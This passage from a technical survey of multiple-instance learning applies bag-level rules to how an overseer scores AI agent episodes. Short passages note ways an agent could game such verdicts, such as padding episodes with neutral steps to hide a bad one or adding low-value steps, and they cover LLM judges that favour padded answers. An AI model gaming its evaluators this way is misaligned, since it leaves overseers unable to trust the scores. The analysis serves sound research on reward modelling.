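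Xu tested how much this matters on artificial bags of 1 to 20 points, each drawn from a rectangle in a plane. Points on one side of a diagonal line were more likely to be positive. Even with thousands of bags, logistic regression inside the wrapper got all the coefficients wrong by the same factor, but such an error doesn't move the line where the probability passes 0.5. With 60 training bags, the wrapper classified new bags as well as a model trained on the true instance labels, and with more than 120 it reached the best possible accuracy.

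The distortion isn't always this harmless. According to Xu, the wrapper works best when the instances in a bag have similar probabilities, because the bag's label is then a reasonable substitute for the instances' own labels. With the best choice of ordinary algorithm, the wrapper was 91 percent accurate on the smaller set of musk molecules and 87 percent on the larger, even though the any-positive rule probably holds there. This may be because the recorded shapes of most of these molecules differ little from one another. Xu also argues that even if only one exact shape binds, the recorded shapes are likely to be close to it rather than identical to it, so several of them provide evidence.

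The wrapper also performs well on other data. In *Learning Instance Weights in Multi-Instance Learning*, Foulds (2008) compared it with three other groups of methods on 15 data sets, choosing the best version of each. The results were seldom more than a few percentage points apart.

### Logistic regression and boosting for bags

An algorithm can avoid the distortion by fitting the bag labels directly. Xu and Frank, in *Logistic Regression and Boosting for Labeled Bags of Instances*, do this with logistic regression, which gives each instance a score βx, a weighted sum of its features, and converts the score into a probability:

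p(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−βx)).

Their algorithm averages these probabilities over each bag and, without needing instance labels, searches for the β that makes the observed bag labels most likely.

They also tried averaging the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), instead of the probabilities. In logistic regression the log-odds are simply the score, so the formula becomes

P(B positive) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(βx₁ + … + βxₙ)/n)).

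This is the same as replacing each bag with the average of its instances and running ordinary logistic regression. It still gives 0.40 for episode B, but it gives 0.09 instead of 0.14 for episode A. Extreme predictions also have more influence. If the probability of A's suspect step rose from 0.95 to 0.999, the mean probability would rise by only 0.005, but the step's log-odds would more than double, from 2.9 to 6.9.

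Xu and Frank call the two versions arithmetic and geometric, and note that in practice it is usually impossible to know which is more appropriate. On the musk molecules, the arithmetic version had error rates of 13.3 and 15.9 percent, and the geometric version 14.1 and 17.7 percent. The geometric version needed more than a thousand bags to estimate β accurately on artificial data that followed it exactly.

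Logistic regression can only draw a straight boundary between positive and negative instances. For more complicated boundaries, Xu and Frank adapted boosting, which combines many simple classifiers and trains each new one to concentrate on the examples that the earlier ones got wrong. In each round, every instance receives its bag's label and an equal share of its bag's weight, and an ordinary algorithm trains a classifier that outputs +1 or −1 for each instance. Let eᵢ be the fraction of instances in bag i for which this output disagrees with the bag's label, and let Wᵢ be the weight of the bag. The algorithm finds the number c that minimizes

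W₁ exp((2e₁ − 1)c) + W₂ exp((2e₂ − 1)c) + …,

with one term for each bag. It then multiplies each bag's weight by its exponential factor and rescales the weights. If c is 1, a bag with 80 percent of its instances wrong becomes 1.8 times as heavy before rescaling, and one with 20 percent wrong shrinks to 0.55 of its weight. To classify a new bag, the algorithm adds up the outputs for all instances over all rounds, each multiplied by that round's c, and takes the sign of the total.

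Like the wrapper, this method gives every instance its bag's label, but for a different purpose. The classifier in each round has to make its average output for a bag agree with the bag's label, so that label is the right target for every instance. With decision trees as the simple classifiers, the error rates on the musk molecules were 12.1 and 16.0 percent, close to those of arithmetic logistic regression.

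### Giving some instances more weight

Assuming that every instance has equal influence works poorly when most instances are irrelevant. If one region in a thousand shows a face, the photograph's mean score is close to zero even when the model gives that region a score near one.

Foulds describes a less obvious problem with a photograph library in which 85 percent of the pictures show tigers and every picture shows an animal with eyes. A region containing eyes comes from a tiger picture with probability 0.85, which sounds like strong evidence. But it is no evidence at all, because every picture in the library has such a region. The probability alone doesn't show whether an instance is informative, so Foulds adds a positive weight w(x) for its influence:

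P(B positive) = (w(x₁)p(x₁) + … + w(xₙ)p(xₙ)) / (w(x₁) + … + w(xₙ)).

This is the weighted collective rule, which reduces to the collective rule when all the weights are equal. Attention and softmax pooling in neural networks also produce weighted means, but their weights can depend on the other instances in the bag.

An overseer can use the weights for severity. Suppose the suspect step in episode A deletes customer records and the other nine only format a report. If the deletion has weight 20 and the other steps have weight 1, the score for A is

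(20 × 0.95 + 9 × 0.05) / (20 + 9) = 19.45 / 29 = 0.67.

Episode B has no such step, so its score stays at 0.40. An overseer who rejects scores above 0.5 now rejects A and approves B, though the plain mean ranked them in the opposite order. Any weight above 9 produces this result. The weight applies whether the step goes well or badly, so a deletion that is almost certainly sound would count just as heavily in the agent's favor.

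Foulds also gives a version without chance, which makes a bag positive if the weighted mean is at least 0.5. This version can come very close to the any-positive rule if positive instances have large weights and all others have weights near zero. Suppose a faulty step has p = 1 and weight W, and each sound step has p = 0 and weight 1. An episode of n steps with a single fault then scores

W / (W + n − 1).

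With W = 1,000 and ten steps, the score is 0.99. But the sound steps still count, and in an episode of more than 1,001 steps they outweigh the fault. Fixed weights can therefore approximate the any-positive rule only for episodes up to a certain length.

### A running balance

Foulds's weighted linear threshold rule adds up the influences of the instances instead of averaging them. Each instance has a class c(x), which is +1 or −1 and gives the direction of its influence, and a positive weight w(x), which gives its strength. The bag is positive if and only if

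w(x₁)c(x₁) + … + w(xₙ)c(xₙ) + b ≥ 0,

where b is a constant called the bias. Foulds illustrates the rule with a student who sends several references with each scholarship application. Each reference helps or hurts the application by a certain amount. The student isn't allowed to read the references, and wants to work out from earlier results which ones to use.

An overseer who follows this rule keeps a running total. If approval is the positive label, good steps add to the total and bad steps subtract from it, so enough good steps can make up for any bad one. The total starts at the bias, so an agent needs good steps to gain approval if the bias is negative, and can make some mistakes before losing approval if it is positive.

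Foulds shows how to rewrite the weighted collective rule as a balance when its cutoff is 0.5. Subtracting 0.5 from the weighted mean gives

(w(x₁)(p(x₁) − 0.5) + … + w(xₙ)(p(xₙ) − 0.5)) / (w(x₁) + … + w(xₙ)).

The denominator is always positive, so dropping it doesn't change the sign. Each instance then has class +1 if p(x) is above 0.5 and −1 otherwise, its new weight is w(x) × |p(x) − 0.5|, and the bias is zero. In episode A, with rejection as the positive label, the deletion contributes 20 × 0.45 = 9 and each of the other steps contributes −0.45. The total is 4.95, so the overseer rejects the episode. In episode B, every step contributes −0.1, so the total is −1 and the overseer approves the episode.

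The conversion also works in the other direction, but only for balances with a bias of zero. One of Foulds's own examples contradicts Foulds and Frank's claim that the two rules become equivalent if the cutoff for the weighted mean can take values other than 0.5. In the example, positive instances have weight 2, negative instances have weight 1, and the bias is −3. A bag with one positive instance has a balance of −1 and is negative, while a bag with two copies of that instance has a balance of 1 and is positive. A weighted mean can't tell these bags apart at any cutoff, because the mean of two identical values is the same as either value, whereas the balance depends on their total.

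With a bias, the balance can also approximate some of the threshold rules from the previous section. If rejection is positive, each faulty step has weight 1, each sound step has a weight near zero and the bias is −2.5, the overseer rejects episodes with three or more faulty steps. As with the any-positive rule, the approximation fails if an episode has enough sound steps.

### Learning the weights

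The bag labels don't specify the weights, so a learner has to estimate them together with the probabilities. Foulds's algorithm for the weighted collective rule starts with the wrapper and equal weights. It then increases the weights of instances with confident predictions, retrains the wrapper with the new weights, and repeats this a fixed number of times. Each update is

new weight = old weight × exp(H₀ − H(x)),

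where H₀ is the entropy, or uncertainty, of the label before the learner looks at the instance, and H(x) is the entropy of its prediction for the instance. The algorithm rescales the weights after each update. When it finishes, it trains a separate model to predict the weights of new instances from their features.

If overseers reject half of all episodes, a step with a predicted probability of 0.95 or 0.05 has its weight multiplied by 1.64 before rescaling, because the two predictions are equally confident. A step at 0.40 has its weight multiplied by only 1.02. The update can still favor faulty steps if the verdicts follow the any-positive rule, because a faulty step then appears only in rejected episodes and all of its copied labels are "faulty". Sound steps appear in both accepted and rejected episodes, so their predictions are less confident and their weights are lower.

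In the tiger library, the update correctly gives no extra weight to eyes, since the prediction of 0.85 is no more certain than the starting probability. But a region with a prediction of 0.15 would get no extra weight either, because 0.15 has the same entropy as 0.85, even though it is strong evidence against a tiger.

Foulds tested the algorithm with nine ordinary learning algorithms on 64 artificial data sets that followed the weighted collective rule. For most of them, learning the weights hardly changed the accuracy of the yes-or-no predictions compared with the plain wrapper, but random forests, which combine many decision trees, did significantly better on 34 of the 64 sets. The predicted probabilities improved much more widely. With a typical learning algorithm, the data sets on which they were significantly better outnumbered those on which they were worse by about 27. Nearly all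 of this improvement came from the data sets in which the weighted mean fully determined the bag's label.

The learned weights don't reliably indicate severity. In the version without chance, a step with weight 1 and probability 0.9 contributes 0.4 to the balance, as does one with weight 4 and probability 0.6, so the two can't be told apart from the bag labels. Repeated updates can also exaggerate chance patterns. In one of Foulds's tests, a small group of instances ended up with about twenty times the weight of its neighbors, probably because the training bags nearby happened to have the same label.

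The weighted linear threshold rule has less of this ambiguity because a single weight describes the strength of an instance's influence. To learn it, Foulds describes each bag by its similarity to every instance x in the training data:

s(x, B) = exp(−‖x₁ − x‖²/σ²) + … + exp(−‖xₙ − x‖²/σ²).

Here x₁, …, xₙ are the instances in the bag, and σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. A linear classifier then gives each training instance a positive or negative coefficient, which moves nearby instances toward one label or the other. The signed weight of a new instance is the sum of these coefficients, each multiplied by the new instance's similarity to the corresponding training instance. An earlier method, MILES, used only the most similar instance in the bag, so an instance's influence depended on what else was in the bag. Summing over all the instances removes this dependence.

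### One verdict per episode

A running balance also appears in reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. Most of the theory assumes a reward after every step. *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback* (Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2021) studies an agent that receives only one binary label, at the end of each episode. The paper's example is a robot folding clothes, where it is hard to say how much each movement is worth but easy to check whether the clothes are folded.

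They assume that the label follows a logistic model. Let τ be the trajectory, the full record of states and actions in an episode, and let φ(τ) be a list of its features. The probability of approval is

P(approval | τ) = μ(w · φ(τ)), where μ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

The agent knows how to calculate the features but not the weights w. If the features of an episode are the sums of the features of its steps, w · φ(τ) is a sum to which each step adds or subtracts a fixed amount. The logistic function makes the verdict uncertain when this sum is near zero and nearly certain when it is far from zero.

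Chatterji and colleagues also assume that there are finitely many states and actions, all episodes have the same length, and the features and weights stay within known limits. Their algorithm estimates w from past verdicts by logistic regression. It then estimates each policy's chance of approval, where a policy is a way of selecting actions, and adds a bonus for features and actions it has had little experience with, so that the agent explores. It chooses the policy with the highest total.

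The measure of success is regret, the total difference in expected approvals between the best possible policy and the agent's policies. With high probability, the regret over N episodes grows no faster than about √N, so the bound on the average regret per episode falls about tenfold when the number of episodes rises a hundredfold. This result doesn't require the features to add up over steps, but finding the best policy in each round may take too much computation.

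A second algorithm does this step efficiently, but it also requires that the features be sums over the steps and that the agent be able to explore every direction in feature space. Its regret bound grows as N^(2/3) in the number of episodes N, so a hundred times as many episodes reduce the bound on average regret per episode by a factor of less than five. *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback* (2025) extends the setting from yes-or-no verdicts to scores with several levels.

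Even when the balance is a simple sum, the best action can depend on what has already happened in the episode. Suppose the agent has one step left and can either do nothing or take a gamble that adds or subtracts 2 with equal probability. At a balance of −3, doing nothing gives a 5 percent chance of approval and gambling gives 14 percent. At +3, doing nothing gives 95 percent and gambling gives 86 percent. To maximize its chance of approval, the agent should gamble when its balance is negative and do nothing when it is positive.

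*Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* (Du, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by having the agent use the verdicts to estimate how much each step is worth, then maximize the expected sum instead of the chance of approval. The gamble doesn't change the expected sum, so this agent has no reason to prefer either choice. The right goal depends on whether the overseer cares about the verdict itself or uses it only to report how well the episode went.

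### Sum or mean

Because all of Chatterji and colleagues' episodes have the same length, their model would work equally well with a mean. Dividing every sum by the same number only changes the scale of the weights. The choice matters when lengths vary. Xu and Frank's geometric version is also a logistic function of step scores, but it uses their mean. If every step has a score of 0.2 in favor of approval, the two give these chances of approval:

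| Number of steps | Logistic function of the mean | Logistic function of the sum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 0.55 | 0.88 |
| 50 | 0.55 | above 0.999 |

If the mix of steps stays the same, an episode's length doesn't affect its mean score, but under a sum, more of the same steps count as stronger evidence. A step with a score of zero leaves the sum unchanged but pulls the mean toward zero, so padding an episode with neutral steps can hide a bad step under a mean but not under a sum. However, an agent can raise its sum by adding steps with small positive scores.

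Xu treats a bag as a sample, which explains why its score should be a mean that doesn't depend on the number of instances. Measuring 200 fruits from a batch instead of 20 gives a better estimate of the batch's condition but doesn't change that condition. The steps of an episode are usually not a sample, since the overseer can see everything the agent did. A mean still suits someone judging the quality of the writing in a report, who wouldn't approve a mediocre report because it was long. A sum better suits someone adding up the benefits and harms of an agent's actions over a day.

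Long episodes also make a sum harder to learn from. Du and colleagues point out that the logistic function is nearly flat when the balance is far from zero, so almost every verdict is the same and a good action is hard to distinguish from a bad one. They study what happens when the overseer divides an episode of H steps into m equal segments and gives a separate yes-or-no verdict on each. If no step is worth more than r in either direction, their regret bound contains the factor

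exp(Hr / 2m).

With fifty steps and r = 0.2, this factor is 148 for a single verdict on the whole episode and 2.7 for five verdicts that each cover ten steps. They also prove that, in the hardest cases, no algorithm can avoid an exponential factor of almost this size. If the overseer reports each segment's actual sum instead of a yes or no, dividing the episode helps much less, because a reported sum doesn't flatten out. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation* (2026) extends the yes-or-no version to segments of different lengths, which the algorithm chooses after each episode ends.

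## Rules based on summary features of the whole bag

All the rules so far start from something about single instances, such as a hidden label, a kind or a weight. The metadata rule assumes only that the bag's label depends on summary features of the bag as a whole:

y(B) = g(f(B)).

Here f(B) is a fixed-length list of numbers describing the bag, such as its size or the averages of its instances' features, and g is an ordinary classifier. The instances don't need labels, even hidden ones.

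These rules summarize each bag as a single row of data, so any ordinary learning algorithm can learn from these rows, usually quickly. The larger musk dataset, for example, shrinks from 6,598 recorded shapes to 102 rows, one per molecule. Two-level classification also builds bag features, but does so to discover kinds of instance.

### Means, minimums and maximums

Dong (2006), in *A Comparison of Multi-instance Learning Algorithms*, tested three simple ways to summarize a bag. The first replaces the bag with the arithmetic mean of each feature, and the second uses the geometric mean. The third records each feature's minimum and maximum, which doubles the number of features.

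Suppose an episode has three steps, each described by its duration in seconds and the number of files it changed: (2, 0), (4, 1) and (30, 0). The arithmetic means are 12 seconds and 0.33 files. The minimums are 2 and 0, and the maximums are 30 and 1. The two maximums come from different steps, since the 30-second step changed no files.

Ordinary logistic regression on bag means is Xu and Frank's geometric version of the collective rule, covered in the previous section. The minimum and maximum can sometimes express the any-positive rule. If a step is faulty exactly when it takes more than 20 seconds, an episode contains a faulty step exactly when its maximum step duration is above 20 seconds. But if a step is faulty only when it takes more than 20 seconds and also changes a file, the minimums and maximums can't always show whether an episode contains a faulty step. The episode above has no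 such step, but its minimums and maximums would be the same if the 30-second step had changed the file.

Minimums and maximums also work poorly for yes-or-no features, as Foulds and Frank note. The maximum is 1 if any instance has the feature, and the minimum is 1 only if all of them do. In a large bag, the maximum is therefore often 1 and the minimum 0, whatever share of the instances has the feature.

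Every summary this short loses information. Suppose the only feature of a step is its estimated probability of being faulty. Episodes A and B are the ones from earlier sections, and C and D are new:

| Episode | Fault probabilities of the steps | Minimum | Maximum | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | one at 0.95, nine at 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.14 |
| B | ten at 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| C | five at 0.95, five at 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
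| D | ten at 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

Episodes A and C have the same minimum and maximum, so any classifier that uses only those two features must give them the same label. But if the steps are independent, the chance of three or more faults is 0.07 for A and above 0.99 for C, so an overseer who tolerates two faults would probably approve A and almost certainly reject C. The mean separates A from C but not from D, although A has a step that is almost certainly faulty and D has none.

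### The set kernel

A support vector machine can use bag features without calculating them, because it needs only a kernel. Gartner, Flach and colleagues, in *Multi-Instance Kernels*, proposed two kernels for bags. The minimax kernel applies an ordinary kernel to the minimums and maximums. The other is a version of the set kernel, which compares every instance in one bag with every instance in the other and adds up the results:

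K(B, B′) = Σ k(x, x′), summed over all x in B and all x′ in B′.

This looks like a detailed comparison of instances, but Foulds and Frank show that it is a metadata method. Any kernel k is a dot product of features, k(x, x′) = φ(x) · φ(x′), even if nobody ever writes those features down. Because the dot product of sums is the sum of the dot products,

K(B, B′) = Σ φ(x) · φ(x′) = (Σ φ(x)) · (Σ φ(x′)),

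where the last two sums run over B and B′ separately. The support vector machine is therefore a linear classifier applied to one list of features per bag, Σ φ(x). For example, let the instances be single numbers and k their product. For the bags {1, 2} and {3, 4}, the four products are 3, 4, 6 and 8, which add up to 21. Multiplying the two sums, 3 and 7, gives the same result.

The choice of φ determines what information the sum preserves. If φ(x) is just x, the sum can't separate episodes A and D, which both total 1.4. If φ(x) also includes x², the sum of x² is 0.925 for A and 0.196 for D, which separates them. If φ(x) includes a constant 1, the sum also contains the number of instances, so the classifier can respond to the length of an episode.

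Gartner and colleagues' version raises k to a power p. They proved that with a large enough p, this kernel can separate the bags under the any-positive rule if k can separate positive from negative instances. A high power lets one large score outweigh many smaller ones. Suppose positive instances score 1 and negative ones 0.8. With p = 1, ten negative instances add up to 8, far more than the 1 from a single positive instance. With p = 20, they add up to only 0.12, while the positive instance still scores 1. The kernel isn't limited to the any-positive rule, and it will fit other rules if the labels follow them.

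### Similarity to target points

Chen, Bi and Wang, in *MILES*, describe each bag by how close it comes to a set of target points. Diverse Density searches for one target point that positive bags come close to and negative bags avoid. MILES allows many targets, which can count for or against a positive label, and uses every instance in the training data as a candidate. The similarity between a bag and a candidate x is like Foulds's sum from the previous section, but counts only the closest instance in the bag:

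s(x, B) = max over j of exp(−‖xⱼ − x‖² / σ²).

With n training instances, each bag becomes a list of n similarities. A linear classifier gives each candidate a weight w(x) and labels the bag positive if the weighted sum of similarities plus a bias b exceeds zero. Most candidates are irrelevant or redundant, so training penalizes the sum of the weights' absolute values, which makes many weights exactly zero.

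Chen and colleagues illustrate the method with points drawn from five clusters in two dimensions. A bag is positive if it contains points from at least two of three particular clusters, so a negative bag can still contain points from one of them. Count rules with fixed kinds can't express this "any two of three" rule. The 40 bags contain 219 points, and each point gives one feature. A plane could separate the positive bags from the negative ones using only three of these features, which came from points the researchers picked near the centers of the three clusters.

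Chen and colleagues tested MILES on each musk molecule after training it on all the others, and it was 87.0 percent accurate on the smaller set and 93.1 percent on the larger. Other classifiers can replace the support vector machine in the final step. Foulds and Frank, in *Revisiting Multiple-Instance Learning via Embedded Instance Selection*, found that boosted decision stumps, which combine many one-question trees, were sometimes more accurate.

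MILES ignores how often a value occurs in a bag because only the closest instance matters. Episodes A and C contain the same two values, but not the same number of times, so each similarity is the same for both episodes.

### Distances between bags

Another approach compares bags with each other and assumes that similar bags tend to have the same label. A nearest-neighbor classifier gives a new bag the most common label among the training bags closest to it, which requires a distance between bags. The usual choice is the Hausdorff distance. For each instance in one bag, it finds the closest instance in the other, then takes the largest of these gaps:

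h(B, B′) = max over x in B of (min over x′ in B′ of ‖x − x′‖).

The distance is the larger of h(B, B′) and h(B′, B). One outlying instance can determine the result, so two variants are also common. The minimal version uses the smallest gap, and the average version uses the mean of all the gaps in both directions. Between episodes A and B, the original (maximal) distance is 0.55, the minimal is 0.35 and the average is 0.36. Between A and C all three are zero, because every step in one episode has an exact match in the other.

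Treating a bag as a probability distribution takes the proportions into account. Møllersen, Hardeberg and Godtliebsen (2018), in *A bag-to-class divergence approach to multiple-instance learning*, use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one distribution f differs from another, g:

D(f, g) = ∫ f(x) log(f(x) / g(x)) dx.

For values that come in separate steps, a sum replaces the integral. In episode A, a tenth of the steps are at 0.95 and nine tenths at 0.05, while C has half at each. The divergence of A from C is 0.1 log(0.1/0.5) + 0.9 log(0.9/0.5) = 0.37, and the divergence of C from A is 0.51. The order matters, so this isn't a distance in the ordinary sense. An alternative, the Bhattacharyya distance, is the same in both directions:

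D(f, g) = −log ∫ √(f(x) g(x)) dx.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence is infinite if f contains a value that g lacks. Møllersen and colleagues give the example of photographs of sea and sky. Suppose some sea photographs in the training set contain deep green and others contain white, but none contains both. A new photograph with both colors is then infinitely far from every training photograph. Møllersen and colleagues therefore pool all the instances of a class and compare the new bag with the class as a whole. The pooled sea photographs contain both colors, so the new photograph's divergence from the sea class is finite. Its divergence from the sky class is still infinite because the sky photographs contain no deep green.

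Pooling doesn't help if the photograph also shows a pink boat and no training photograph contains pink. A modified measure proposed for such cases is meant to give little weight to values that are rare in both classes.

### Simple summaries against purpose-built algorithms

Dong compared sixteen algorithms on fifteen data sets. For most of the sets, Dong trained each algorithm on 90 percent of the bags, tested it on the rest, and repeated this with 100 random splits. The table gives some of the average accuracies. Diverse Density represents the algorithms that assume the any-positive rule. The methods in the next three columns all use support vector machines with the same type of kernel. The last column is Citation-KNN, a nearest-neighbor method based on the minimal Hausdorff distance. It classifies a new bag using the bag's nearest neighbors and the bags that have the new bag among their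 own nearest neighbors.

| Data set | Diverse Density | Mean | Minimum and maximum | Set kernel | Citation-KNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk molecules, smaller set | 85% | 90% | 93% | 87% | 90% |
| Musk molecules, larger set | 80% | 85% | 83% | 85% | 85% |
| Molecules that cause mutations | 80% | 79% | 71% | 85% | 74% |
| Photographs of elephants | 81% | 77% | 78% | 82% | 50% |
| Photographs of tigers | 72% | 74% | 73% | 80% | 50% |
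| Proteins of the thioredoxin family | 90% | 85% | 77% | 86% | 88% |

The summaries did better than Diverse Density on the musk molecules, for which Dietterich and colleagues introduced the any-positive rule. Dong lists a wrapper's 90.68 percent as the best result on the smaller musk set, but the minimum and maximum reached 92.56 percent. Diverse Density did better on the proteins, but its lead is less impressive than it looks because only 25 of the 193 proteins belong to the family, so answering "no" every time would score 87 percent.

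In Dong's own ranking, simple summaries came first on three of the fifteen data sets. Two of those three contain the same twenty trains with the labels swapped, and the task is to tell eastbound trains from westbound ones. A decision tree using arithmetic means scored 93.5 percent on both versions, compared with 56 percent using geometric means and 54 percent using minimums and maximums. Each test included only two trains, so even this large difference is weak evidence for the arithmetic mean.

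The choice of classifier mattered as much as the choice of summary. On the smaller musk set, the minimums and maximums gave 78 percent with a decision tree and 93 percent with a support vector machine. Dong tried many combinations of summary and classifier, so the best score for each data set partly reflects luck.

The distance methods were less dependable. Citation-KNN scored exactly 50 percent on the photographs in every split, the same as giving every photograph the same label. Dong also tested a nearest-neighbor method that fits a bell curve to each feature of each bag and compares the curves by Kullback–Leibler divergence. It scored between 31 and 46 percent on three versions of the mutation data, where always choosing the more common label would score about 67 percent.

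### Accurate verdicts without instance labels

A classifier that predicts bag labels accurately from summaries may provide no information about individual instances. For example, it might recognize most photographs of tigers by their average amount of green, because tigers often stand in front of plants, but that average couldn't be used to locate the tiger. The classifier's accuracy also isn't evidence that the instances have meaningful labels, since the metadata rule doesn't assume that they do.

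Some methods can still label instances with an extra step. Chen and colleagues calculate how much each instance contributes to the bag's score in MILES. An instance that isn't the closest to any selected target is "void", and removing it doesn't change the score. The other instances share the weighted similarities, and those that contribute more than a threshold count as positive.

The bag labels don't determine the threshold above which an instance counts as positive. Suppose three instances contribute 1.6, 1.2 and 0.5, and the bias is −3. The total is 0.3, so the bag is positive. Chen and colleagues divide the bias equally among the contributing instances, which gives a threshold of 1 and makes two of the instances positive. With a threshold of 1.5, only one would be positive, but the prediction for the bag would be the same. They say the choice of threshold depends on the application.

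### Verdicts on length, tone and variety

The metadata rule describes an overseer who judges properties that no single step has. A report can be too long even if none of its sentences is. Its tone can be inconsistent because some paragraphs are formal and others chatty, even if either style would be acceptable throughout. If we score each paragraph for formality, the gap between the minimum and maximum scores measures this inconsistency. An overseer might also dislike a report with too many headings, or an episode in which the agent keeps trying the same action.

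There is good evidence that some evaluators, at least language models, respond to length. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) reviews earlier tests in which GPT-4, as a judge, tended to prefer longer answers to shorter ones of comparable quality. One correction models the judge's preferences with length as a separate term, then removes that term. The corrected results agreed better with Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on people's votes, which suggests that GPT-4 favored longer answers more than the voters did.

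Length can also be a proxy for content. Another analysis in the same review concluded that longer answers win mainly because they contain more information. If so, particular passages may account for the verdict, and a rule in which every instance contributes might describe it better.

*Judging the Judges* (2026) separates the two explanations with two kinds of answer pairs. In the first, the longer answer was padded. Three of the five judge models preferred it, with bias scores from 0.24 to 0.44, where zero means no preference. Claude slightly preferred the shorter answer (−0.12), and GPT-4o was close to neutral (−0.04). In the second, the shorter answer had been cut off and the longer one was complete. All five models usually chose the complete answer, with accuracies from 0.88 to 1.00. Claude and GPT-4o therefore favored longer answers when the extra length added content, while the other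 three also favored padding.

The effect also depends on the task. *Teaching and Evaluating LLMs to Reason About Polymer Design Related Tasks* (2026) found only weak correlations, at most 0.15, between an answer's length and its score from a model judge. GPT-5's answers were two to four times as long as those of models trained for the task, but the extra length did not raise their scores. Finding out whether a judge follows a length rule therefore requires testing it on the task in question.

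### Dividing the verdict among the steps

Suppose an overseer rejects every episode of more than fifty steps, and an agent takes sixty. Removing any ten steps would win approval, so no particular ten are at fault. Labeling each step with its episode's verdict would still make some kinds of step look worse than others. If 80 percent of web searches occur in overlong episodes but only 30 percent of formatting steps do, searches would look much worse than formatting. An agent that learned from these labels might replace its searches with formatting steps without making the episode any shorter.

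Rules that require variety have a different problem, which is how to credit repeated actions. Suppose the overseer requires at least five kinds of action, and an approved episode has exactly five, one of which the agent performed twice. The episode would still be approved if we removed either copy, but not if we removed both. We could credit the first copy, the second, or half to each, and we can't tell from the verdict which to prefer.

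A linear classifier on summed features does have an exact division, because its score is a sum over the steps:

w · Σ φ(x) = Σ w · φ(x).

For the overseer with the fifty-step limit, the only relevant feature is the constant 1. With a weight of −1 and a bias of 50.5, the score is positive for fifty steps or fewer and negative for more. Each step contributes −1, regardless of whether it was essential or useless and whether the overseer approved the episode. A process reward model trained on these contributions would learn to give every step the same score.

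## Verdicts that depend on the order and context of steps

None of the rules so far depends on the order of the instances in a bag. Shuffling them doesn't change the bag's counts, sums, means or maximums, so it can't change the label. The rules that give each instance a hidden label, kind or weight would also give it the same one in any other bag.

Deleting a file can violate both assumptions. Suppose an agent backs up a file and then deletes the original to free up space. Nothing is lost, so the overseer approves the episode. If the agent deletes the file first and then runs the backup, the file is gone and the overseer rejects the episode. Both episodes contain the same two steps, so every rule in the previous sections gives them the same label, even though the deletion is harmless in the first and a serious fault in the second.

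One way to make the any-positive rule work again is to describe each step together with its context, so that "deleting a file that has a backup" and "deleting a file that has none" are different kinds of instance. However, whoever writes these descriptions has to know in advance which parts of the history the overseer cares about.

### A hidden state between steps

Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, learn the relevant history from the labels. They work on reward modeling, which infers from human judgments what an agent should aim for. A bag is a trajectory, an instance is the state and action at one step, and the bag label is a number called the return. Most earlier work assumed that a person scores each step separately and adds up the scores. Early and colleagues add a hidden state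 h, which changes during the episode and affects the score of each step:

G = R(s₀, a₀, h₁) + R(s₁, a₁, h₂) + …, where hₜ₊₁ = δ(hₜ, sₜ, aₜ).

Here sₜ and aₜ are the state and action at step t, R is the reward for a step, and δ updates the hidden state. In the file example, h could be 0 until the agent makes a backup and 1 afterward. If the reward for deleting the file is −10 when h is 0 and 0 when h is 1, the return is −10 when the agent deletes the file first and 0 when it makes the backup first. The return depends on when the backup happens, although the reward for the backup step is 0 in both episodes.

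The hidden state can represent a fact about the environment that is missing from the recorded states, or something in the person's mind, such as a mood. The same mathematics applies to both, provided the hidden state doesn't affect later events in the environment. This excludes an overseer who loses patience and interrupts the agent.

Early and colleagues used a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which processes a sequence one step at a time and passes a list of numbers from each step to the next. This list serves as the hidden state, and they limited it to two numbers so that they could plot it. They compared four models:

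- The memoryless model scores each step separately and adds up the scores.
- The final-state model runs the LSTM over the whole episode and predicts the return from the last hidden state. To get a reward for a single step, it predicts a return before and after that step and takes the difference.
- The stepwise model turns the hidden state into a reward at every step and adds up the rewards, so training acts on the rewards directly.
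- The direct-input model does the same but also uses the features of the current step, which leaves the hidden state free to represent the history.

Four of the five tasks take place on a small map, and the recorded state contains only the agent's position. In Timer, each step in a treasure zone loses the agent one point during the first 50 steps and earns one point after that. In Moving, the treasure zone slides from side to side. In Key, the treasure is worth nothing until the agent has collected a key from another zone. In Charger, each step in a charging zone adds 0.02 to a charge, up to a maximum of 1, and each step in the treasure zone earns the current charge. The fifth task is a version of the video game Lunar Lander in which the craft must spend 50 steps on the landing pad, then take off and hover.

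For each map task, the researchers generated 5,000 episodes of random actions, filtered to include a wide range of outcomes. Formulas supplied the returns, so the true reward for every step was available for checking. These are the average squared errors on new episodes for three of the tasks:

| Model | Timer, returns | Timer, steps | Key, returns | Key, steps | Charger, returns | Charger, steps |
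|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memoryless | 130.8 | 0.217 | 7.76 | 0.011 | 7.78 | 0.025 |
| Final-state | 3.15 | 101.8 | 0.36 | 0.010 | 0.69 | 0.037 |
| Stepwise | 7.31 | 0.263 | 0.49 | 0.002 | 0.63 | 0.005 |
| Direct-input | 0.61 | 0.073 | 0.39 | 0.001 | 0.13 | 0.001 |

All three models with a hidden state predicted returns far better than the memoryless model, but they didn't always predict the rewards for single steps well. On Timer, the final-state model's step rewards were typically off by about 10, although no true reward is larger than 1. This model calculates step rewards as differences, which its training never involved. The stepwise model's training did involve them, but it still recovered Timer's step rewards slightly less accurately than the memoryless model.

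### Training agents on the recovered rewards

Early and colleagues then trained agents using the three LSTM models, each of which supplied the rewards and added its hidden state to the agent's observations. The hidden state is necessary because an agent that observes only its position can't tell whether it has already collected the key. Agents trained with the true rewards but no hidden state did poorly.

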